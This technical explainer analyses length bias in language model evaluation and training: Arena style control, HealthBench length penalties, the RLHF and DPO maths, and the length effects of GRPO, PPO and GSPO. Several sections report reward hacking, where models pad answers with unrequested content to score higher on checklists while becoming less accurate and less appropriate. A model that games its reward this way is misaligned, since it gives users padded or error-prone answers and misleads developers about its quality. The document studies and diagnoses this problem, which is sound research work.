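In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. The leaderboard already used a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the equation is:

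log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing by the two answers' total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, though both gaps are 20 tokens. The coefficient γ measures how strongly raters favor longer answers, and the strengths are the corrected scores.

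Length had a far larger effect than any formatting feature. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues point out that the votes are observational. If better models also explain their reasoning at greater length, the regression can attribute votes to length when voters were responding to the explanations.

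The leaderboard, now called Arena, has kept changing its regressions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it made the ordinary regression the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added two terms to the regressions for text, images, search and documents. One accounts for the advantage of appearing on the left, and the other for models from the same developer as earlier turns in the conversation. Its ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, also uses signs of what people did with the work, such as downloading a file or trying again. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

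### The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

A checklist can favour length even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for adjusting scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. The adjustment is a straight line:

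adjusted score = raw score − p × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty p for every 500 characters over the threshold is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for HealthBench. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,775 characters, which is 775 over the threshold. The penalty was therefore 1.55 × 1.47, or 2.3 points, which lowered its score from 40.7 to 38.4.

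| Model | Professional: length | Raw | Adjusted | HealthBench: length | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,973 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,872 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2,285 | 33.8 | 32.9 | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 2,775 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Adjusting scores for length doesn't change the order of the models on HealthBench Professional, but it reduces GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 6.9 points to 5.5. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 Instant has the highest raw score, but GPT-5.5 Instant has the highest adjusted score. The adjustment also removes the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3.

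The value of p is based on OpenAI's own models, so another developer's model might gain more or less from each extra paragraph. Because the adjustment is linear, it also raises the scores of short answers. On HealthBench Hard, where p is 3.92, the formula would add 15.7 points to an empty reply, while GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score there is 20.2. As with the truncated answers on AlpacaEval, anyone using the adjusted score should check that it doesn't inflate the scores of very short answers.

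### What a corrected score leaves unchanged

Correcting a score can change which model a buyer chooses, but not how any model writes. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to the clinicians' questions average 2,775 characters whether its score is 40.7 or 38.4, and a clinician still has to read them. If the developer keeps training with the uncorrected ratings, the next model may write even longer answers.

Developers can instead retrain the rater, which does affect any model they later train with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on 1,000 extra pairs that ranked the preferred answer above a lengthened version of the rejected one. The reward models then chose the longer answer 15.2 percentage points less often in the equal-content test. Their disagreement with people's choices fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the experiment doesn't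 show that retraining made them better at telling when people preferred the longer answer.

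## Tracing longer answers to preference and checklist training

A model can end up writing twice as much after training on the choices of raters who pick the longer of two equally good answers only 60% or 65% of the time. This is because training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher on every prompt, rather than matching the proportions of raters' choices, and even a slight preference for longer text affects the score.

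### How training magnifies a small bias

A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that Arena uses to rank whole models. For two answers A and B to one prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

The probability that raters prefer one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is 200 tokens longer and the raters' bias toward length adds 0.6 units to its reward. Then raters prefer A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

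Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of log(trained probability ÷ starting probability). Each output therefore contributes its reward minus β times that logarithm. At the optimum this contribution is the same for every output, because otherwise shifting probability to an output with a higher contribution would raise the total. Rearranging gives

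trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

With β = 0.1, the bias of 0.6 units multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(6), or about 400. If the starting model wrote a hundred answers like B for every one like A, the trained model would write about four like A for every one like B. The raters favoured A by odds of only 1.8 to 1, but dividing the bias by β raises those odds to the tenth power.

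Real training runs stop before reaching this optimum, so the formula shows how strongly training favors longer answers but doesn't predict how long they will get. It also magnifies every other difference in reward, including the reward for being correct. But a model can add sentences to almost any answer, even when it can't work out the correct one.

### Length and reward in three settings

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers got longer during preference training, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came with the added length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in a conversation,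 one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
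| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Reward models magnified the raters' preference for longer answers before reinforcement learning began. In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. On most pairs, confidence stayed near zero. The confident rankings mostly favoured the longer answer, and so did most of the confident mistakes. The reward models had apparently learned little from most of the data and relied on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer won.

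To calculate the share of the gain at equal length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. In WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but only by 0.02 within bands, a share of 2%. Few WebGPT or Stack answers from before and after training fell into the same band, so the researchers repeated the comparison with three times the KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Like style control, this method attributes to length any improvement that comes with it, so a share of 2% doesn't mean that the other 98% of the gain came from padding.

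In another run, the researchers threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

Some training runs rewarded answers only for their length relative to a target. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. Language models standing in for human raters then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's answers to 500 prompts per setting. Answers from the length-only runs won about as often as answers from the runs with a learned reward.

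The judges responded to more than length, though. In WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length. Whether or not they are right, a 58% win rate is poor evidence that training with the reward model added anything that a length target would not have.

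Most attempts to stop answers from getting longer failed. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a rescaled reward, a length penalty, and leaving long outputs out of training. The length penalty kept the reward from rising in WebGPT and Stack, and leaving out long outputs did the same in Stack and RLCD. In every run where the reward did rise, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and they won only 41% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary training. Balancing the preference data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. In Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens that beat ordinary training 57% of the time. In WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than guessing, and in RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

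The researchers cut off sampling at 256 tokens, so the averages of 230 and 257 may understate the growth. The results also apply only to training for helpfulness. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness instead, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3 and answers did not get longer, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless.

### How DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

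DPO skips the reward model but relies on the same two formulas. Solving the second one for the reward gives

reward = β × log(trained probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. Training then adjusts the model so that the formula gives a high probability to the raters' choices.

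Preference training can reinforce any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, including length. When the rejected answer is shorter, training lowers its probability, including that of the end token that closed it. If this happens in enough pairs, the model becomes less likely to stop early on other prompts too. Pairs with a shorter chosen answer have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on the mix of pairs.

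Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers in all three settings, where longer answers had won 56% to 63% of the pairs. Answers grew from 100 tokens to 164 in WebGPT, from 203 to 248 in Stack, and from 59 to 68 in RLCD, which was less growth than with reinforcement learning. But the DPO models were less accurate at recognizing which answer raters preferred (57%, 62% and 78%) than the separate reward models (62%, 70% and 80%). A team therefore can't assume that switching to DPO will solve the length problem.

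### Checklists that ask for more content

Checklist training can lengthen answers too, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during checklist training on 12,519 medical prompts. On HealthBench, whose doctor-written checklists were not used in training, the average grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444.

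The researchers sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 of the prompts by type. Criteria that require the answer to include something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria about errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

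They then compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Longer answers met more of the criteria asking for content (a correlation of 0.525), but length had no relation to the criteria about errors and unwanted content (−0.005). The researchers rightly caution that this doesn't establish causation. Length and content scores both rose during training, so anything else that changed during training could have caused both increases. A better test would shift weight from the criteria about content to those about faults and keep everything else the same.

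Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Part of the reversal in preference may come from the judges' instructions to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors.

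The number of claims matters more to a reviewer than these ratings do. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more false claims (0.204). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.008). The additional errors came with the additional claims, much as in the backup reply with fourteen claims nobody had asked for.

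### Whether length itself made the answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports even greater growth. Training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on medical checklists lengthened its answers from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters.

The researchers used a judge model to score answers on two sets of criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

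Length seemed a likely cause of the low appropriateness scores, so the researchers halved the maximum response length during training. Answers were 42% shorter, at 6,800 characters, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Scores improved when the researchers combined the criteria differently, without rewording them. In one version, an answer got credit for a group of criteria only if it met all of them, and appropriateness reached 34.9. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score, and appropriateness reached 36.7. Answers in both versions still averaged more than 10,000 characters.

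The researchers blame the loss on the usual practice of adding up points, which lets an answer miss the crucial advice and make up the score with easy extras. They conclude that length was not the cause. Their experiment shows that a large cut in length does not fix the loss, but it is weaker evidence on whether length does any harm, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Only a strong KL penalty brought answers close to their original length, at 4,100 characters. Appropriateness was then 49.3, but coverage had risen by less than two points, so the model had also learned little.

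To test why the answers grew, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, and naming a checklist item without explaining it raised it by 7.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it. The incentive to add text was therefore present before training began. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

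### Checklist training that shortened answers

Checklist training can also shorten answers. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed doctors' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable ones and had a judge model select those relevant to each prompt. After training on these, the model's final answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683. Training on the doctors' own criteria shortened them to 425 tokens.

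One of their examples shows why shorter answers could score higher. The prompt gives a few facts about a child's ear infection and asks for a structured clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported and suggested further treatment. The trained model's note contained only the facts in the prompt.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a small Qwen model to follow complex instructions. At the checkpoint they selected, its answers to 81 validation prompts had shrunk by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. But they selected that checkpoint from ten because it had the best score, and length showed no steady trend over the 50 training steps. The score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and a second judge, scoring fresh answers, found a smaller gain that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that checklist training shortens answers, but it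 does show that such training doesn't always lengthen them.

| Study | Task | Criteria per prompt | Average length before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Medical questions | about 26 | 2,086 → 5,778 characters |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medical questions | about 30 | 3,000 → 11,700 characters |
| Yang and colleagues | Clinical notes and other health data tasks | about 12 | 683 → 364 tokens |
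| Rao and Callison-Burch | Complex instructions | about 7 | 1,097 → 733 tokens |

The most obvious difference is in the content of the criteria. One of the 29 criteria Yang and colleagues use is that the answer should not be long, redundant or verbose. Another forbids invented clinical information, and some subtract from the reward when an answer has a fault. The doctors' original criteria probably include similar ones, since the 29 came from them.

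But a criterion of this kind may not be enough to shorten answers much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one that asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and gave it between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the other criteria. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, but answers only shrank from 11,700 characters to 10,600.

The judge also has to detect when an answer is too long. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, which also scored their training runs, on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It identified 14 of the 20 replies that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too long. Such a judge would often give a wordy answer full marks for conciseness.

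The tasks also differ. A clinical note has a fixed form and a limited set of facts, so a model can usefully add less to it than to an answer to an open medical question. The shorter checklists may have helped for the same reason, but a short checklist can still reward unrequested material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers science questions with an average of 7.5 criteria, some of them negative, and adding such material to the answers still raised the reward by 10.8 points.

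Training settings may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria, including the instruction to be brief, into the prompt during training. Rao and Callison-Burch's model hardly moved from its starting point, with a KL divergence below 0.003. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no KL penalty. With one added, answers stayed above 12,000 characters at β = 0.005 and 0.01 and fell to 4,100 only at β = 0.04.

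None of the four studies varied these factors one at a time across the two kinds of task, so it isn't clear which mattered most. A team that trains on checklists should first measure how much of the checklists' weight rewards adding content, because it can do this before training.

### Finding the cause in a training run

A team that trains its own model can find out which stage made the answers longer and whether the reward was responsible. The first step is to log answer length, excluding any reasoning trace, at every checkpoint with the same prompts and settings. Comparing lengths before and after each stage shows where the growth began. If answers were already long after fine-tuning, the example responses used in that stage are a more likely cause than the raters.

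Checkpoints should be close together at the start of training, because answers can get worse early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Looking at several checkpoints also guards against relying too much on one result, such as the 33% reduction in *Autorubric*, which came from a single checkpoint in a run with no steady trend.

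If length and reward rise together, the next step is to compare rewards within length bands. These invented numbers show the calculation for 100 answers before training and 100 after:

| | Short answers | Their average reward | Long answers | Their average reward | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| After training | 20 | 1.1 | 80 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

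The overall reward rose by 0.7, but it rose by only 0.1 within each length band. About 14% of the gain therefore remains when length is held equal, and the rest comes from writing long answers more often. Real bands should be much narrower than these two. Each band also needs answers from both before and after training. If the lengths barely overlap, the team can compare with an earlier checkpoint.

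A low share doesn't show that length itself raised the reward. To test that, the team can run the padding test on the starting model's answers and score them with the training reward. It should add three more versions of each answer: one with correct but unrequested material, one without the key recommendation, and one paraphrase. If padding raises the score more than paraphrasing does, the reward model or judge has a length bias. If only the unrequested material raises it, the reward is higher for extra content whether or not the user needs it, and retraining the judge to ignore length won't fix that.

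The last step is a length-only control. The team trains a second model from the same starting point, with the same prompts and KL penalty, but rewards it only for reaching a target length. The team can use Singhal and colleagues' formula for this reward, with the first model's average length as the target. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model takes less compute, but it is a weaker control because it doesn't change how the model writes.

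The team then runs its usual evaluation of both trained models against the starting model. If they win equally often, that evaluation can't show that the original reward taught the model anything beyond writing more. The two models could still be good at different things, so people who would use the answers should compare them directly. If the model trained on the original reward clearly does better, the training did teach something useful, and the team needs a way to shorten the answers without losing that improvement.

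## Tracing longer outputs to reasoning training

Reasoning training rewards correct final answers and uses no rater, so length bias can't explain why outputs often grow during it. One possible reason is that longer reasoning solves more problems, so training reinforces it. Another is that the formula that turns rewards into model updates can favour long outputs even when the extra text doesn't help solve the problem. Only growth that comes from the formula counts as length inflation, but both kinds look the same on a chart of average length.

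The reward applies to a whole attempt, meaning the reasoning trace and the answer together, and most studies report only the combined length.

### The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a base model with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek rewarded attempts for having a correct final answer and following the required format, but not for their length.

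The model's average response grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek interpreted the longer responses as the model learning to use "more thinking time". The model increasingly checked earlier steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one stage of training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

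A change to the token limit supports this interpretation. DeepSeek limited attempts to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some problems had apparently needed more tokens than the old limit allowed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were more sceptical. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, R1-Zero's attempts were about eight times as long as the base model's, whether right or wrong. Correct attempts averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong attempts averaged 1,039 and 8,206. But the base model already wrote phrases like "wait" and "Aha!" before reinforcement learning. The researchers also collected 100 attempts from R1-Zero at each question where it sometimes rechecked its work. On nearly half of these questions, the attempts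 with rechecking were no more accurate than those without. This may understate the value of rechecking, since a model may do more of it when a solution is going badly.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) tested the effect of rewarding longer outputs in small models that answer questions about images. Outputs became much longer while accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that length itself does not improve reasoning.

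### How GRPO treats long and short attempts

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its usual form, it handles each problem as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
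4. It divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt and applies the result to every token.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive result more likely and tokens with a negative result less likely.

The two calculations are:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

push on each token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the attempt

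Suppose a model makes four attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If one attempt of each kind has 500 tokens and the other has 2,000, the pushes are:

| Attempt | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |
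| Correct, short | 500 | +1 | +0.002 |
| Correct, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |

Dividing by length gives each token of the short wrong attempt four times the penalty of a token in the wrong attempt that is four times as long. The model therefore learns to avoid short wrong attempts faster than long ones, which favours longer outputs when it is wrong. Each token of a short correct attempt likewise gets four times the encouragement, so training favours shorter outputs when the model is right.

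This may not explain R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole and doesn't divide by length, so the paper leaves open whether DeepSeek's software did. R1-Zero's correct attempts also grew as much as its wrong ones, which is the opposite of what dividing by length encourages. A habit learned from failed attempts could still carry over to successful ones, because the model produces each attempt without advance information about whether it will fail.

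### Removing the division by length

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of the attempt's length. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With a constant of 2,000, each token in the example above would get a push of +0.00025 or −0.00025, however long the attempt is.

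Researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, attempts grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, attempts kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong attempts were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy overall. The early growth in both runs may have been useful work, but the later growth under GRPO looks like length inflation. Since Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from the GRPO formula, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from removing the division by length.

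The division does not seem to contribute much to accuracy either. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on only correct or only wrong attempts, with both the standard formula and the corrected one. On AIME 2024, the correction changed accuracy from 34.0% to 33.7% for training on correct attempts and from 35.0% to 33.2% for training on wrong ones.

Researchers can also look for the formula's effect by tracking the lengths of correct and wrong attempts separately. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL in Name Only?* for a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct attempts grew only slightly longer, while wrong attempts first became shorter and then much longer. When the researchers trained the model on correct attempts alone, length stayed about the same.

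This pattern fits the formula, but it could also arise because, as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which take more work. Following the same problems throughout training would be a fairer comparison. Leaving out wrong attempts can also lower accuracy. The model trained only on correct attempts solved 53.6% of the Countdown problems, compared with 71.4% under GRPO. For a model a third of the size, however, training only on correct attempts did better (44.0% against 37.7%).

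The problem extends beyond GRPO to implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by the attempt's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found the division in all of them. A team checking its own training for this bias therefore needs to read the code as well as the formula.

### A related formula that shortens outputs

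Dividing by length can also make outputs shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied a successor to GRPO called group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the model by clipping, which ignores text whose probability has already moved too far. GRPO clips individual tokens, while GSPO clips whole attempts. With a common setting, GSPO clips more wrong attempts than correct ones, so correct attempts dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter of these.

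The researchers trained a model that reads text and images with both algorithms, keeping everything else the same. Its attempts grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. They then corrected GSPO by multiplying each attempt's contribution by its length, which cancels the division, and called the result LUSPO. They compared the two versions on two text models:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO → LUSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy |
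|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% | 11.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% | 59.2% → 76.3% |

Removing the bias made these models' outputs at least 1.5 times as long, whereas Dr. GRPO made outputs shorter. A team therefore can't rely on a length-neutral formula to keep outputs short, because removing a length bias shortens outputs only if the bias had favored longer ones. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that GSPO had been cutting useful work, although the new formula may have helped in other ways too.

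Removing the division from GRPO had a noticeable effect in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias in GRPO itself "not very significant", because correct and wrong attempts contribute about equally to each update. The advantages in a group do always add up to zero, but the researchers didn't run GRPO without the division, so the Dr. GRPO experiment is more direct evidence.

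The size of the effect probably depends on the model, because dividing by length changes little if all the attempts at a problem are about equally long. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured how much length varied among attempts at the same problem at the start of training. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation was 110% of the average length. Under GRPO, this model's wrong attempts became much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. For a model that had already learned to write long traces from DeepSeek R1's outputs, the standard deviation was only 45% of the average length, and training was stable.

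### Problem difficulty

The choice of training problems can affect output length as much as the algorithm does. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their image model with GSPO on a set of mixed science questions, and its outputs got shorter. After they added a set of harder mathematics problems, the same algorithm made the outputs longer. Harder problems need more steps, so longer attempts earn the reward more often.

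Training on problems that a model never solves can also lengthen its outputs. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had always failed. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5, so the model had no successes to learn from. Its outputs still grew longer, and as they did, the training loss, which PPO minimizes, fell.

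Their explanation starts from how PPO spreads a reward over an attempt. With a typical setting, the last token gets the full reward, the token before it gets 95%, the one before that gets 95% of 95%, and so on. For any attempt of more than about a hundred tokens, these shares add up to roughly 20 times the reward. The software then averages over all the tokens. Leaving aside the adjustments that PPO makes for expected rewards, a reward of −0.5 gives:

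average penalty for 500 tokens = 20 × 0.5 ÷ 500 = 0.02

average penalty for 2,000 tokens = 20 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005

A model that keeps failing can therefore reduce its average penalty by writing more, while a model that usually succeeds gets a larger average reward for short attempts.

This calculation also divides by length, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty on length from that of the formula. The model fails more often on harder problems, and the formula determines how those failures affect length. Fatemi and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't depend on dividing by length. Training on a wrong attempt makes its end token less likely, as DPO does with a short rejected answer, while training on a correct attempt makes its end token more likely.

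They also object to Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of GRPO. They point out that a longer attempt has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. In the earlier example, the total push on a wrong attempt is indeed −1 at either length. But with a constant divisor, the long attempt would get four times the total push of the short one, so dividing by each attempt's length does soften the penalty for long wrong attempts. Both accounts predict that failure lengthens outputs and success shortens them, so we can't tell from a rising average length which is right.

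Impossible problems don't have this effect in GRPO. If every attempt in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt is correct. When Mu and colleagues had a model attempt each problem in two popular training sets eight times, only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong attempts. Under GRPO, only problems with mixed results can put pressure on length.

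The growth can still spread to easy problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) selected problems that a model already solved on every attempt before GRPO training. These problems would have contributed little or nothing to the updates, yet the model's outputs on them grew longer, as did its outputs on similar test problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning training causes length inflation, because accuracy on the selected problems could not improve. Fine-tuning on examples also lengthened outputs on these problems, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. A team can run the same check on its own model by measuring output length at every checkpoint on problems that the starting model always solves.

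Some of the extra text comes after the model has found the solution. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. To measure this more generally, the researchers divided the position of the first step containing the correct answer by the total number of steps. Models with more reasoning training or greater ability did not score substantially better. The researchers call the extra tokens redundant, but their measure uses an answer key that the model doesn't have, so some of the 452 tokens may have been a reasonable check.

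Reasoning training can also shorten outputs when the task needs little reasoning. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model receives several candidate solutions, which already contain most of the reasoning, and produces a final answer from them. Its outputs became shorter early in training, and a version that wrote no reasoning trace was only slightly less accurate.

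### Accuracy at different lengths

Correct attempts tend to be shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs averaged 6,953 tokens on correct attempts and 14,576 on wrong ones. The gap also appears in models without reasoning training. This doesn't show that shorter attempts would be more accurate, since hard problems lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes.

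Nohara and colleagues ran a better test by training many versions of the same model on the same problems, varying how strongly the training discouraged length. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per attempt, while the version with no length restriction solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. Another model showed the same pattern on programming tasks. The decline remained when the researchers doubled that model's maximum output length during testing, so cut-off attempts don't explain it.

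Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, because its unrestricted version did as well as its best restricted version or slightly better. Another exception was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, where accuracy rose with length across the whole range for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem, so a team that picks a limit using easy problems may set it too low for hard ones.

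To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers sampled many attempts at each problem and looked at the most common answer. It kept getting better with length, even where the accuracy of individual attempts had stopped rising. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models each make ten attempts at two problems:

| | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | Attempts correct | Most common answer correct |
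|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter attempts | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10; 6 share one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 problems |
| Longer attempts | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10; the rest all differ | 55% | 2 of 2 problems |

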